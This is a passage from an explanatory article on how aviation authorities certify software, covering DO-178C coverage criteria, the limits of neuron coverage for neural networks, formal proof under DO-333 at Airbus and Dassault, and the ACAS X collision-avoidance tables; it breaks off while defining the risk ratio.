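# Testing and proof in the aviation certification of learned components

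## How aircraft software is approved and what changes when part of it is learned

In aviation certification, a public authority examines an aircraft design and decides whether it may enter service. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, has to show that its design meets the airworthiness rules. For software, it does this mostly with reviews and tests, and sometimes with mathematical proof.

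Engineers developed these methods for programs that people write line by line from a specification. A learned component is a part of an aircraft system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead. Manufacturers want such components for tasks that are hard to program by hand, such as recognising the surroundings in poor visibility, and they have begun to bring the first ones to the authorities. Which evidence the authorities should accept is still partly undecided. Applicants seek certification credit, which is an authority's agreement that a piece of evidence satisfies an objective it requires.

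### From a hazard to a level

The airworthiness rules set out what a design must achieve but mostly leave open how to show that it does. The authorities therefore publish means of compliance, which are methods they have agreed in advance to accept. For the systems of large transport aeroplanes, the main American text is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which offers "acceptable means, but not the only means". An applicant with an unfamiliar technology can propose another method and try to persuade the authority to accept it. Applicants with learned components have to do this.

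Engineers start with a hazard assessment. They list the ways each aircraft function could fail or misbehave, work out the effects on the aeroplane and the people in it, and grade each of these failure conditions by severity. The severity determines how rare the condition must be and sets the design assurance level of the software involved, a letter from A to E that determines how much evidence the applicant must produce. The table combines the FAA's severity classes with the structural coverage requirements set out in a NASA tutorial (2001).

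| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | Statement, decision and modified condition/decision |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | Statement and decision |
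| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | Statement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less | D | None |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | None |

The figure of 10⁻⁹, one occurrence in a billion flight hours, has a rougher origin than its precision suggests. The FAA traces it to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials there took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour as the budget for all system-related catastrophes together. Analysing every hazard to show that the sum stayed within the budget was impractical, so they assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and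 gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The probability limit applies to each failure condition separately and does not predict how often aeroplanes will crash. Meeting the limit is also not sufficient. A single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and a favourable calculation counts for little if experience indicates that the condition does occur.

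These probabilities suit pumps and circuit boards, whose failure rates engineers can measure. A programming mistake, by contrast, is present from delivery and takes effect whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. NASA has stated that the statistical quality methods used for physical devices do not apply to software, and no test campaign could run long enough to measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour anyway. Testing every case is also impossible, since the designers of a complex system may not even be able to list all its states. The FAA's guidance therefore points applicants to development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors while the system is being built. The safety assessment gives software a level rather than a failure probability. For a flight-control program, the applicant shows that its engineers built and checked the software with the rigour of level A,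 and the authority accepts that as sufficient.

### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA issued in December 2011, sets the rigour required at each level. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent document as ED-12C. The FAA accepts the standard through *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and EASA does so through *AMC 20-115D* (2017). DO-178C is formally voluntary, but an applicant who prefers another method must show EASA that it gives an equivalent level of software safety.

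The standard describes objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence that they have been met. An applicant who uses it must satisfy every objective for the assigned level, and higher levels have more objectives. For instance, tests must cover the high-level requirements at levels A to D, but the low-level requirements only at A to C.

Those two kinds of requirement belong to a chain that runs from the purpose of a system down to the machine code. In a simplified, invented example, a system requirement is that the spoilers, wing panels that rise after touchdown to reduce lift, deploy automatically on landing and never in flight. A high-level software requirement is that the software commands deployment when the wheels carry weight and the pilot has armed the system. A low-level requirement specifies one function, with its inputs and output, in enough detail for a programmer to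 write it. Then come the source code and the executable program. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes the checks along the way. Reviewers compare each step with the one above it, and every item must trace to something higher up. They also check that the requirements are accurate, consistent and verifiable. In requirements-based testing, testers run the executable on cases derived from the requirements at both levels, with normal and abnormal inputs, and take the expected results from the requirements, not from the code.

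Moy and Ledinot, writing from within the industry, reported that aircraft software projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. They also reported that no death had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, came out in 1992. That record is remarkable, but it excludes any deaths caused by software that correctly implemented a bad requirement.

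### Structural coverage on two conditions

Requirements-based tests may never run code that no requirement called for, and that code could do something nobody intended. DO-178C addresses part of this problem with structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercised. NASA insists that structural coverage is a measure and not a kind of test. When it reveals code that never ran, engineers have to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

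The level determines how thorough the measure is. Suppose the spoiler function should contain the line "if wheels loaded and system armed, then deploy", but the programmer has typed "or" instead of "and".

| Situation | Required result | Result with the mistyped "or" |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground, armed | Deploy | Deploy |
| In the air, not armed | Stay down | Stay down |
| In the air, armed | Stay down | Deploy |
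| On the ground, not armed | Stay down | Deploy |

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and the landing with the system armed achieves that by itself. Decision coverage requires the whole condition to come out both true and false, so the tester adds the case of an unarmed aeroplane in the air. Both tests pass without revealing the mistake. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires only at level A, also requires tests showing that each separate condition can change the outcome on its own. Whichever operator the code contains, the tester must then try both mixed situations, an armed aeroplane in the air and an unarmed one on the ground. In both, the mistyped program raises the spoilers when it should not. The number of tests remains manageable, because a decision with ten independent conditions can need as few as 11 tests to reach MC/DC,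 compared with 1,024 to cover every combination.

Even at level A, tests make up only part of the evidence. The section list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) puts reviews and analyses of the requirements, architecture and source code under verification, alongside testing. Software reliability models appear much later in the list, among the alternative methods. A supplement, DO-333, lets formal proof replace some tests. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) summarises DO-178C as holding that verification is not simply testing and that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors.

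### What breaks with a neural network

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples.

The chain of requirements breaks when a component is learned. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes the problems. The intended behaviour comes from the training data instead of written "shall" statements. Engineers can still write a high-level requirement ("report the position of the runway corners to within two pixels"), but they cannot write the low-level requirements beneath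 it, because nobody knows how to specify which patterns of pixels make a runway corner, which is probably why they need a network. Traceability is also lost, because a reviewer can ask which requirement a line of code serves but cannot trace a weight of 0.37 to any requirement. Engineers also train the network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on modest avionics hardware, which can introduce small numerical differences.

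SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compared the existing standards with the way developers build machine-learning systems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance does not provide enough confidence on its own. EASA's response, which it calls learning assurance, adds planned checks on the data and the training process.

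The old evidence that remains is mainly the final test. Developers set aside some data during training and measure how well the network does on it. Valentin and colleagues argue that this cannot support an assurance case on its own, since a good score on a finite set may reveal little about how the network handles inputs outside that set, and the score alone cannot show whether the network has learned what a runway looks like or picked up some accidental feature of the images. That seems right. Testing has always had this weakness, but the reviews and traceability that used to back it up are now missing.

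Structural coverage might look like the one safeguard to survive, because a network does run as ordinary code. A network of three neurons is enough to show why it does not. Let it compare two altimeters with readings a and b, in hundreds of feet, and report how far apart they are. Two hidden neurons feed one output neuron:

- h₁ = max(0, a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, b − a)
- y = max(0, h₁ + h₂)

With these weights the answer is always correct. Suppose instead that training wrongly left a minus sign in the last line, so that y = max(0, h₁ − h₂). In a test with a = 3 and b = 1, the first hidden neuron gives 2, the second gives 0, and the output is 2, which is correct.

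The network's code is a short loop that computes each neuron's weighted sum and returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Our single test ran every line of that loop. It also took both branches of the decision, since one neuron had a positive sum and another a negative one. The decision contains only one condition, so MC/DC is complete as well. The test therefore achieves 100 per cent on every coverage measure that DO-178C requires at level A. Yet with a = 1 and b = 3 the network outputs 0, which means perfect agreement, even though the altimeter readings differ by 200 feet.

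The mistake lies in the weights, which the program handles as a table of numbers. A network with a million neurons can run on the same few lines of code as a small one, with a longer table. Bezzecchi and colleagues make the general point that a single test case can reach full coverage of the code. DO-178C provides for verifying such tables, which it calls parameter data items, but checking a table requires knowing what its entries should be.

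### Counting neurons instead of lines

Software researchers tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks by measuring neurons instead of code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In trials on fifteen networks, ten randomly chosen inputs always ran all the code, but neuron coverage never passed 34 per cent, and it stayed below 4 per cent on the networks that steered a car. They then built a search program that altered inputs to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors. In one, a steering network correctly turned left on a picture of a bend but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy.

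The idea works well at first on the altimeter network. With the threshold at zero, the test a = 3, b = 1 activates two of the three neurons. The inactive one is the second hidden neuron, which is where the fault is. A tester who adds a = 1, b = 3 to activate it will see the wrong answer.

But suppose a different training run had produced h₂ = max(0, b − a − 1) and y = max(0, h₁ + 2h₂). Both tests now give the correct answer of 2, and together they activate all three neurons, so neuron coverage is complete. Yet with a = 1 and b = 2 the network still outputs 0, indicating no disagreement, and with a = 1 and b = 6 it outputs 8 when the correct answer is 5. Activating a neuron once shows very little about what it contributes at other input values.

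*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) describes several later, finer measures. K-multisection coverage divides the range of outputs each neuron produced on the training data into k slices and counts the slices that the tests reach. Top-k measures are based on which neurons in a layer respond most strongly. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapted MC/DC. In its sign-sign version, the tests must show that one neuron switching on or off, while the rest of its layer keep their signs, can switch a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) gathered six of these proposed measures into a single tool.

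The evidence since then has mostly gone against them. The basic measure can be far too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100 per cent, and reports faulty behaviour that appeared only after coverage was complete. By contrast, Pei and colleagues found that even 10,000 images of handwritten digits left between a sixth and two fifths of the neurons uncovered. The threshold probably explains much of the gap, since they set it at 0.75 on rescaled outputs and a threshold of zero is much easier to pass. An authority would have to choose a value, and the grounds for choosing one are unclear.

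More damagingly, higher coverage does not reliably go with finding more errors. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared sign-sign coverage, a measure modelled on the strictest coverage criterion in aviation, with the share of adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool the network) in 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for an image classifier. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) counted faults instead and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier comparison in which coverage-guided searches found fewer defects than searches that follow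 the network's own gradients. In coverage's favour, retraining with the gradient method did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided search had found, which suggests that the two searches find different defects.

The newest study concerns language models, which are far removed from avionics. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared how much coverage rose with inputs that cause errors and with inputs that had only harmless noise added. The difference was 0.32 per cent, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from the inputs being new rather than from their causing errors. Coverage did track the variety of a test set in most of the configurations tested, so it may be useful as a rough check that the tests are not all alike.

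These results don't show what would happen on a small avionics network with five inputs, and several of the studies use adversarial examples as a stand-in for faults, which is debatable. A simpler objection applies to certification, even if the correlations had been favorable. An engineer who finds an uncovered branch in ordinary code can trace it back to a requirement or discover that it has none. Tracing an uncovered neuron this way is uninformative, because no requirement is written for individual neurons.

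### Testing, simulation and proof

Engineers can't use coverage to decide when they have tested a learned component enough, so the evidence for it has to come from some mixture of testing, simulation and proof, three terms that people use loosely. Testing means running the component on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with what a requirement or a labelled example prescribes. A passed test establishes that the component was right on those inputs.

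A simulation runs the component inside a computer model of the aircraft and its surroundings, where the component's outputs affect what it receives next. Running the simulation on many randomly drawn situations gives an estimate of how often something goes wrong. This estimate is only as reliable as the model and the method used to draw the situations.

Proof here means formal analysis, a mathematical check that a property holds for every input in a stated set, tested or not. A sound method never reports a false property as true, but its proof covers only that property and that set, and it depends on the assumptions of the analysis.

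## Proof in place of unit tests at Airbus and Dassault

Airbus began replacing some of its unit tests with mathematical proofs in 2002, nine years before the industry standard explained how to do so. DO-178B, the edition then in force, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as an "alternate method". Joyce (2011) explains in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that this left the applicant solely responsible for convincing the authorities, which was apparently not easy for the A380 airliner.

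A unit test runs a single function and compares its results with the low-level requirements for that function. DO-178B recognised only testing as a way to show that the executable program met its requirements, and it relied on structural coverage to show that the tests were sufficient. Airbus therefore needed another way to show that its proofs were sufficient. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus gave the authorities a completeness argument, which used proofs and reviews to show that the proved properties covered everything the code could do.

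Other users of DO-178B had complained to RTCA and EUROCAE that it was hard to get credit for formal methods, and one objected that there were no objective criteria for judging such a project. In 2005 the two bodies set up a subgroup to address these complaints, and its members eventually included engineers from Airbus, Dassault, the FAA and EASA. Their work became DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, dated December 2011. An applicant who follows it still has to defend the particular proof but no longer has to defend the use of proof in general.

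### What DO-333 requires

Brown, Delseny and colleagues set out the conditions in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* while the subgroup was still drafting them. The notation must have a mathematically defined syntax and meaning, so that each formula can be read in only one way. The applicant must justify the claim that the method is sound, and must describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis. For instance, a proof that a function never divides by zero may hold only while the measured airspeed stays above 30 knots, and the applicant must then show that it does.

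Most requirements are first written in English, and engineers then translate them into formulas. DO-333 requires a review or analysis to show that the formal version is a conservative representation, meaning that anything true of the formal version is also true of the original. Joyce gives the example of a power supply that either input x or input y can switch on, and input z switches off. An engineer simplifies the model by leaving out y. In the simplified model, the power stays off after z until x arrives. A sound tool will prove this, even though y also switches on the real supply. A conservative model would let the power come on at any moment, without a stated reason. Joyce admitted that it was not entirely clear how an applicant could show that a formal model represents an informal requirement conservatively.

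### One function, tested and proved

Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, print a real Airbus function together with its contract. The function belongs to a driver for hardware that copies data around memory while the processor does other work, and it reports whether a transfer has finished. It reads a 32-bit status register. One bit, worth 4, is 1 while the transfer is in progress. Another, worth 16, is 1 after an error. In simplified form:

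```
status = contents of the status register
if the busy bit of status is 1, return BUSY
otherwise, if the error bit of status is 1, return ERROR
otherwise, return OK
```

A function contract has a precondition, which the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the function must then deliver. The precondition here is that the caller passes the address of a valid channel. (The published contract leaves this implicit, and Airbus checks such assumptions with a separate tool.) The postcondition is that the function reads the register exactly once and returns the right result:

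| Busy bit | Error bit | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | BUSY |
| 0 | 1 | ERROR |
| 0 | 0 | OK |

A tester might try the register values 4, 16 and 0. These three tests run every line and take both branches of each decision. Each decision has only one condition, so the tests also achieve MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C. If the programmer had checked the error bit before the busy bit, all three tests would still pass. But with a register value of 20, which sets both bits to 1, the function would return ERROR instead of BUSY, and the caller might restart a transfer that was still running.

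A careful tester would probably add the value 20 and find the mistake. It would be harder to find the mistake if the programmer had typed 5 instead of 4 as the number that picks out the busy bit. The function would then also report BUSY whenever an unused bit worth 1 was set, and all four tests would pass. A fast computer could perhaps test all of the register's roughly 4.3 billion possible values, but a function with two such inputs has the square of that number of combinations.

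A proof tool works from the contract instead of from chosen inputs. Airbus uses Frama-C, a toolbox for analysing C programs. For each path through the function, it works backwards from the postcondition to a condition that must hold on entry, and an automatic solver then tries to prove that condition for all inputs. The correct version returns BUSY only when the busy bit is 1, and the contract requires BUSY in exactly that case, so the solver succeeds. The version that checks the error bit first returns ERROR whenever the error bit is 1. That result is right only if the busy bit is 0, which nothing guarantees, so the proof fails. The proof also fails when the programmer types 5 instead of 4, and nobody has to think of the value 20 or the unused bit. Airbus's tools proved the actual function without human help.

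The proof also covers the rule that the function must read the register only once. Hardware can change the register at any moment, so a function that read it twice might combine the busy bit from one instant with the error bit from another. A test that holds the register constant would not reveal this mistake.

Unit proof depends on low-level requirements, which a neural network does not have, so it cannot carry over to networks directly. A proof about a network has to start from a requirement on the whole network.

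### What replaces structural coverage

When proofs replace a function's tests, there are no test runs from which to measure structural coverage. Engineers still need to find the problems that this coverage would reveal, and DO-333 provides four activities for this.

The applicant has to prove each requirement completely and verify the assumptions. The set of requirements must also be complete, with an output specified for every input condition and an input condition for every output. For the transfer function, the tool can confirm that the table's three rows cover every combination of the two bits. If the designers had forgotten the last row, the tool would detect the omission.

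The proof would not reveal a distinction that the designers never made. According to Airbus's notes on the register, the busy bit is also 0 after a channel abort. The contract has no separate result for an abort, so an aborted transfer that left the error bit at 0 would be reported as OK. The rest of the driver may well rule this out, but the proof succeeds either way. Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement, and observe that errors in software already in service tend to be in the requirements more than in the code.

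The applicant must also check that each output depends only on the inputs named in the design. The remaining activity is to search for code that serves no requirement, including code that can never run. Under DO-333, the applicant does this through reviews or non-formal analyses, because any tool that found all such code would also raise too many false alarms to be usable.

An applicant who cannot show that the requirements are complete has to go back to structural coverage. The subgroup thought it practical to establish coverage for a component with either proof or tests, but not with a combination of the two, and Joyce feared that some applicants would end up doing almost as much testing as before. Airbus later found a workable way to combine them by choosing proof or testing for each function. A configuration file records whether engineers have proved each function or tested it to the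 required level of structural coverage.

### Compulsory tests and the compiler

Brown and colleagues state that testing will always remain mandatory and will be the main way to verify the executable program. Engineers have to check that the software works on the real computer, with its actual timing and connections. Airbus writes its high-level requirements informally, so it still verifies them with tests. Souyris and colleagues give another reason to keep testing: a new aircraft often has new flight-control hardware as well as new software, and the huge software test campaigns also expose hardware faults. A company that cut those tests could lose that benefit.

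Unit tests usually run the compiled program, so they also test the compiler's output. A proof about the source code does not cover compilation, and a compiler fault could produce object code for which the proved property is false. DO-333 therefore requires evidence of property preservation, meaning that the properties proved about the source code still hold for the object code that runs on the aircraft.

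Airbus first dealt with this by analysing the object code its compiler produced, including the effects of the compiler's settings. It later began to introduce CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof that the compiled program behaves like the source. For level A software, Airbus says this removes the need for a separate analysis tracing object code back to source code.

Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, was more sceptical and saw no reasonable way to gain that confidence in a compiler for all possible cases. Moy manages SPARK, a language and set of proof tools for programs in Ada, at the software company AdaCore. He proposes instead to run the integration tests with the contracts switched on as checks inside the program. If the compiler had broken a property, a contract would very probably fail during these tests. Engineers then run the same tests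 with the contracts switched off and compare the outputs, to make sure that the checks did not change the results. CompCert offers a stronger guarantee, since Moy's method is still a test, but it only helps a company that writes in C and is willing to change compilers. Neural networks raise a similar problem, because a proof about the trained model must still hold after the model is converted for the avionics computer.

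### The record at Airbus

Caveat, the tool Airbus used for the A380, had been under trial for several years. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999) presented the first research results. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris) describes how Airbus then replaced unit testing with unit proof on a critical application of the A380. The paper stresses that the change affected only the design phase and the unit checks. This probably made it easier to accept. Airbus went on to use unit proof for parts of the software on the A400M military transport and the A350 airliner.

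Engineers write the low-level requirements as formulas during design, and the tool tries to prove that each C function meets its own, using simple stand-ins for any other functions it calls. This keeps the proofs small enough to run mostly automatically. But a function can satisfy its own contract and still call another function on a wrong assumption about what it does. Souyris and colleagues call these mistakes design bugs and say that unit proof does not cover them. In 2009 Airbus was researching proofs over groups of functions to catch them.

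Unit proof did not cover run-time errors, such as a number growing too large for its allotted memory. Such an undefined operation can invalidate a proof about everything that comes after it. Airbus checked for these errors with another tool, Astrée, which it could run on programs of 500,000 lines. Astrée raised almost no false alarms, but only on the family of control programs for which its developers had specialised it.

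Moy and Ledinot reported in 2013, without giving a figure, that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even with the additional analyses. Much of the saving came from maintenance, since engineers can rerun a proof automatically after a change. Brahmi and colleagues report that verification had grown to about 70 per cent of the cost of developing this kind of software, and that Airbus set out to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent. Airbus created new languages for design documents and generated the inputs to the proof and test tools from those documents. It also replaced Caveat, which had become obsolete, with Frama-C.

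Airbus had not reached its target by 2018, when it was using the new process on two medium-sized projects. It had no definite measurements yet, but its engineers were very confident of a 50 per cent gain. They could verify about 90 per cent of the code by unit proof and used tests for the rest, such as assembly code. About 90 per cent of the proofs ran automatically once engineers had supplied the loop invariants, which are statements that hold on every pass through a loop. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes the work with Airbus to make Frama-C's proofs more automatic. These accounts all come from Airbus or its partners, and the 50 per cent gain is a forecast. Still, Airbus has kept investing in proof since the 1990s, so it presumably finds it worth the money.

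### Robustness at Dassault

Dassault instead used proof to check whether abnormal inputs could break the internal assumptions of its flight-control software, such as the range of values that a library function can handle. Its engineers had argued each case by hand, because tests had looked costly and inconclusive. From 2004 they experimented with proof on software for Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines that a program generated from graphical models.

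They turned to abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with safe overestimates. If a tool has established only that x lies between 0 and 10, it may calculate that x − x lies between −10 and 10. The correct answer, 0, is inside that range, so the tool has not missed any possible value. But it may warn about values that can never occur. Sound methods usually have this drawback, and much of the skill lies in keeping the ranges narrow.

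Apart from run-time errors, the software had a few hundred properties to check. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 per cent of them, and the engineers used deductive proof, the method from the transfer example, for the rest. An expert took roughly a month to set up the analysis, mostly to find a few additional statements that kept the ranges from growing too wide. The manual work it replaced took about a month per release, so Dassault saved no time on the first release and about a month on each later one, until a substantial change to the algorithms required new set-up work. Since Dassault had never done this job by testing, its figures do not show whether proof takes less work than testing.

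### NASA's flight guidance system

The published accounts from Airbus and Dassault didn't give other companies a worked example of the paperwork. NASA commissioned one from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012. The resulting *DO-333 Case Studies* applies three families of formal methods to a dual-channel flight guidance system, which calculates the pitch and roll commands that the pilot sees on a display and the autopilot follows.

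One study uses theorem proving, in which a tool proves a property mathematically, often with an engineer's guidance. This method can handle difficult properties, though some proofs are too hard to complete. Another uses abstract interpretation, which runs with little human help but suits simpler properties. The third uses model checking, which explores every possible behaviour of a model and produces a counterexample if a property fails. Very large models can exceed the tool's capacity.

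Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, gives some of the properties from the model-checking study, which concern the logic that selects the guidance mode. For example, exactly one mode must be active, and the vertical approach mode may be active only if the lateral approach mode is too. Results like these can show that the low-level requirements are consistent and comply with the high-level ones, two objectives that companies traditionally meet with reviews. NASA intended the studies to illustrate such evidence, not to be a complete certification effort, so they are a poor guide to how many errors each method would find in practice.

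Cofer (2012), in *DO-178C*, reports error counts for another Rockwell Collins product, the software that manages windows on a cockpit display. Engineers used proof to check 563 properties across five subsystems and found 98 errors. One subsystem, with only 43 properties, had 56 of the errors. Another had about 10³⁷ possible states, far too many to test individually. The errors were in the design models, from which a program later generated the source code, so engineers could correct them before any code existed. Rockwell Collins still tested the code in the conventional way.

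### Qualifying the proof tool

A faulty proof tool could miss a fault in the aircraft software. If a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody checks its output, DO-178C requires the applicant to qualify the tool, which means showing the authority that it is dependable enough for the job. DO-178C also determines the level of qualification, and a companion document, DO-330, explains how to carry it out.

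The evidence required depends on the harm the tool could do. A code generator can put errors into the aircraft's software, so for level A software it needs TQL-1, the most demanding qualification level. A tool that only verifies can at worst miss an error, so TQL-5, the least demanding level, is normally enough. If the applicant also relies on the tool's results to skip other verification or development work, the tool needs TQL-4 for level A and B software.

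At TQL-1 to TQL-4, the tool's developers have to meet essentially the same objectives as the developers of safety-critical software. At TQL-5, the applicant only has to state what the tool should do for its user and show with test cases that it does so. Souyris and colleagues confirm that Airbus qualified Caveat with a set of representative cases under the similar rules of DO-178B.

An applicant can therefore submit a proof that covers billions of inputs, produced by a tool that has only passed some tests. DO-333 requires the underlying method to be sound, typically shown by peer-reviewed papers, but leaves the soundness of the program that implements it to tool qualification. Cofer observes that formal methods researchers imagine much stricter requirements, and worries that tightening them would discourage companies from using proof at all. The compromise seems reasonable for conventional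 code, because a tool fault matters only if it hides a real fault in the software and the tests on the target computer also miss that fault.

A more satisfying solution is to have the tool write out its proof so that a smaller program can check it, since checking a finished proof is usually easier than finding one. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* considered whether an applicant using the model checker Kind 2 could qualify the small proof checker instead of Kind 2 itself. In a companion study, NASA worked through the qualification process for two other tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk. All of these qualifications were simulated and were not part of a real aircraft project.

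### Use since 2011

DO-333 spread slowly. In February 2017, Moy wrote that no certification project had yet acknowledged using it, and he attributed much of this to a lack of agreement about how to apply it. Moy's employer sells proof tools, so he had little reason to play down their success. Some companies may have used DO-333 without announcing it. The best-known successes began before DO-333 existed. They include Airbus's work and that of Lockheed Martin, which was using SPARK in 1997 for control software on the C-130J transport.

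Airbus meanwhile intended to use its new process on all new avionics software projects. The next two were the flight warning computer for its single-aisle airliners and a multi-function computer for the regional aircraft maker ATR. Others in the industry still had questions about how to interpret the supplement, DO-333, nine years after it came out. *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, answers a question from industry about which objectives apply when an applicant uses formal methods to verify the executable program. The forum, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, replied that the objectives for the program itself stay the same, but the checks on the verification results change.

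## The ACAS X lookup table: simulated encounters and a proof side by side

Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system as a last protection in case flight planning and air traffic control fail to keep two aircraft apart. The system tracks nearby aircraft and issues an advisory, or instruction to manoeuvre, in the final minute before a possible collision. Engineers call the protected aircraft the ownship and the other one the intruder. The system in general use, TCAS, follows if-then rules. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the FAA supported a successor because TCAS gave pilots too many needless alerts as traffic grew, and because changing one rule could alter the collision risk in ways that were hard to predict.

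The successor to TCAS is a family of systems called ACAS X. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, issues climb and descent advisories as TCAS does. ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. Both rely on a large table of scores that a computer calculates long before the flight, so no engineer writes the individual decisions. Researchers later trained neural networks to reproduce the turn table of ACAS Xu, and these became one of the first test cases for proving properties of such networks.

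### Calculating the scores

Designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of decisions whose results are partly random. The model consists of the possible states of the encounter, the available advisories, the probability of reaching each next state, and a penalty for each undesirable event. In ACAS X, a near collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one. The probabilities account for an intruder that accelerates at random and a pilot who responds late.

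A method called dynamic programming then finds the best advisory for each state by working backwards from the moment of possible collision. In an invented example, a collision scores −100 and an advisory to turn scores −1. Two aircraft are one second from a possible collision. Without a turn, they have a 50 per cent chance of colliding, so the expected score is −50. A turn reduces the chance to 10 per cent, so the expected score is −1 − 10 = −11. The computer stores both scores and uses the higher one, −11, as the value of this state, because the system will advise a turn.

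Suppose that, a second earlier, the intruder is off to one side and has a 5 per cent chance of drifting onto that collision course. Waiting scores 0.05 × (−11) = −0.55. Turning at once would cut the chance to 1 per cent but scores −1 + 0.01 × (−11) = −1.11. Waiting is better, so the pilot gets no alert. The computer repeats this calculation for earlier and earlier moments until the table is full.

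The scores are optimal only for the chosen penalties and probabilities. The developers of ACAS X spent 15 months tuning it, alternating between simulating the system and adjusting it.

Sensors never measure the state exactly in flight, so the tracking software supplies several possible states with weights. The system averages the scores over these states, then picks the advisory with the highest score. It also applies adjustments called online costs, for example to discourage descents close to the ground.

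The ACAS Xu lookup table for turn advisories has seven inputs. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the input ranges that the neural networks later covered.

| Input | Range or values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | Full circle |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | Full circle |
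| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | Nine values from 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | Any of the five |

The five advisories are clear of conflict (no action needed), weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second. Even a strong advisory takes 30 seconds to turn the aircraft 90 degrees, so the system has to select an advisory early.

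### Simulated encounters

Requirements-based testing needs an expected result for each test, but nobody has an independent list of the right advisory for every state. So the developers instead evaluated the complete system by simulating encounters and counting how often the aircraft came too close.

The simulations depend on an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly when they are near each other. For ACAS X, researchers extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States and used them to fit two Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one quantity depends on others. One network supplies the starting positions and speeds, and the other supplies the changes from moment to moment. The model preserves links between quantities, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at high altitude. Kochenderfer,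 Espindle and colleagues (2008) list radar data sets for such models ranging from 1,683 encounters at 12 radar sites to 427,367 encounters at 134 sites.

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs would be an actual collision. The main safety measure compares the same kinds of encounter with and without the system:

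risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system ÷ probability of an NMAC without it.

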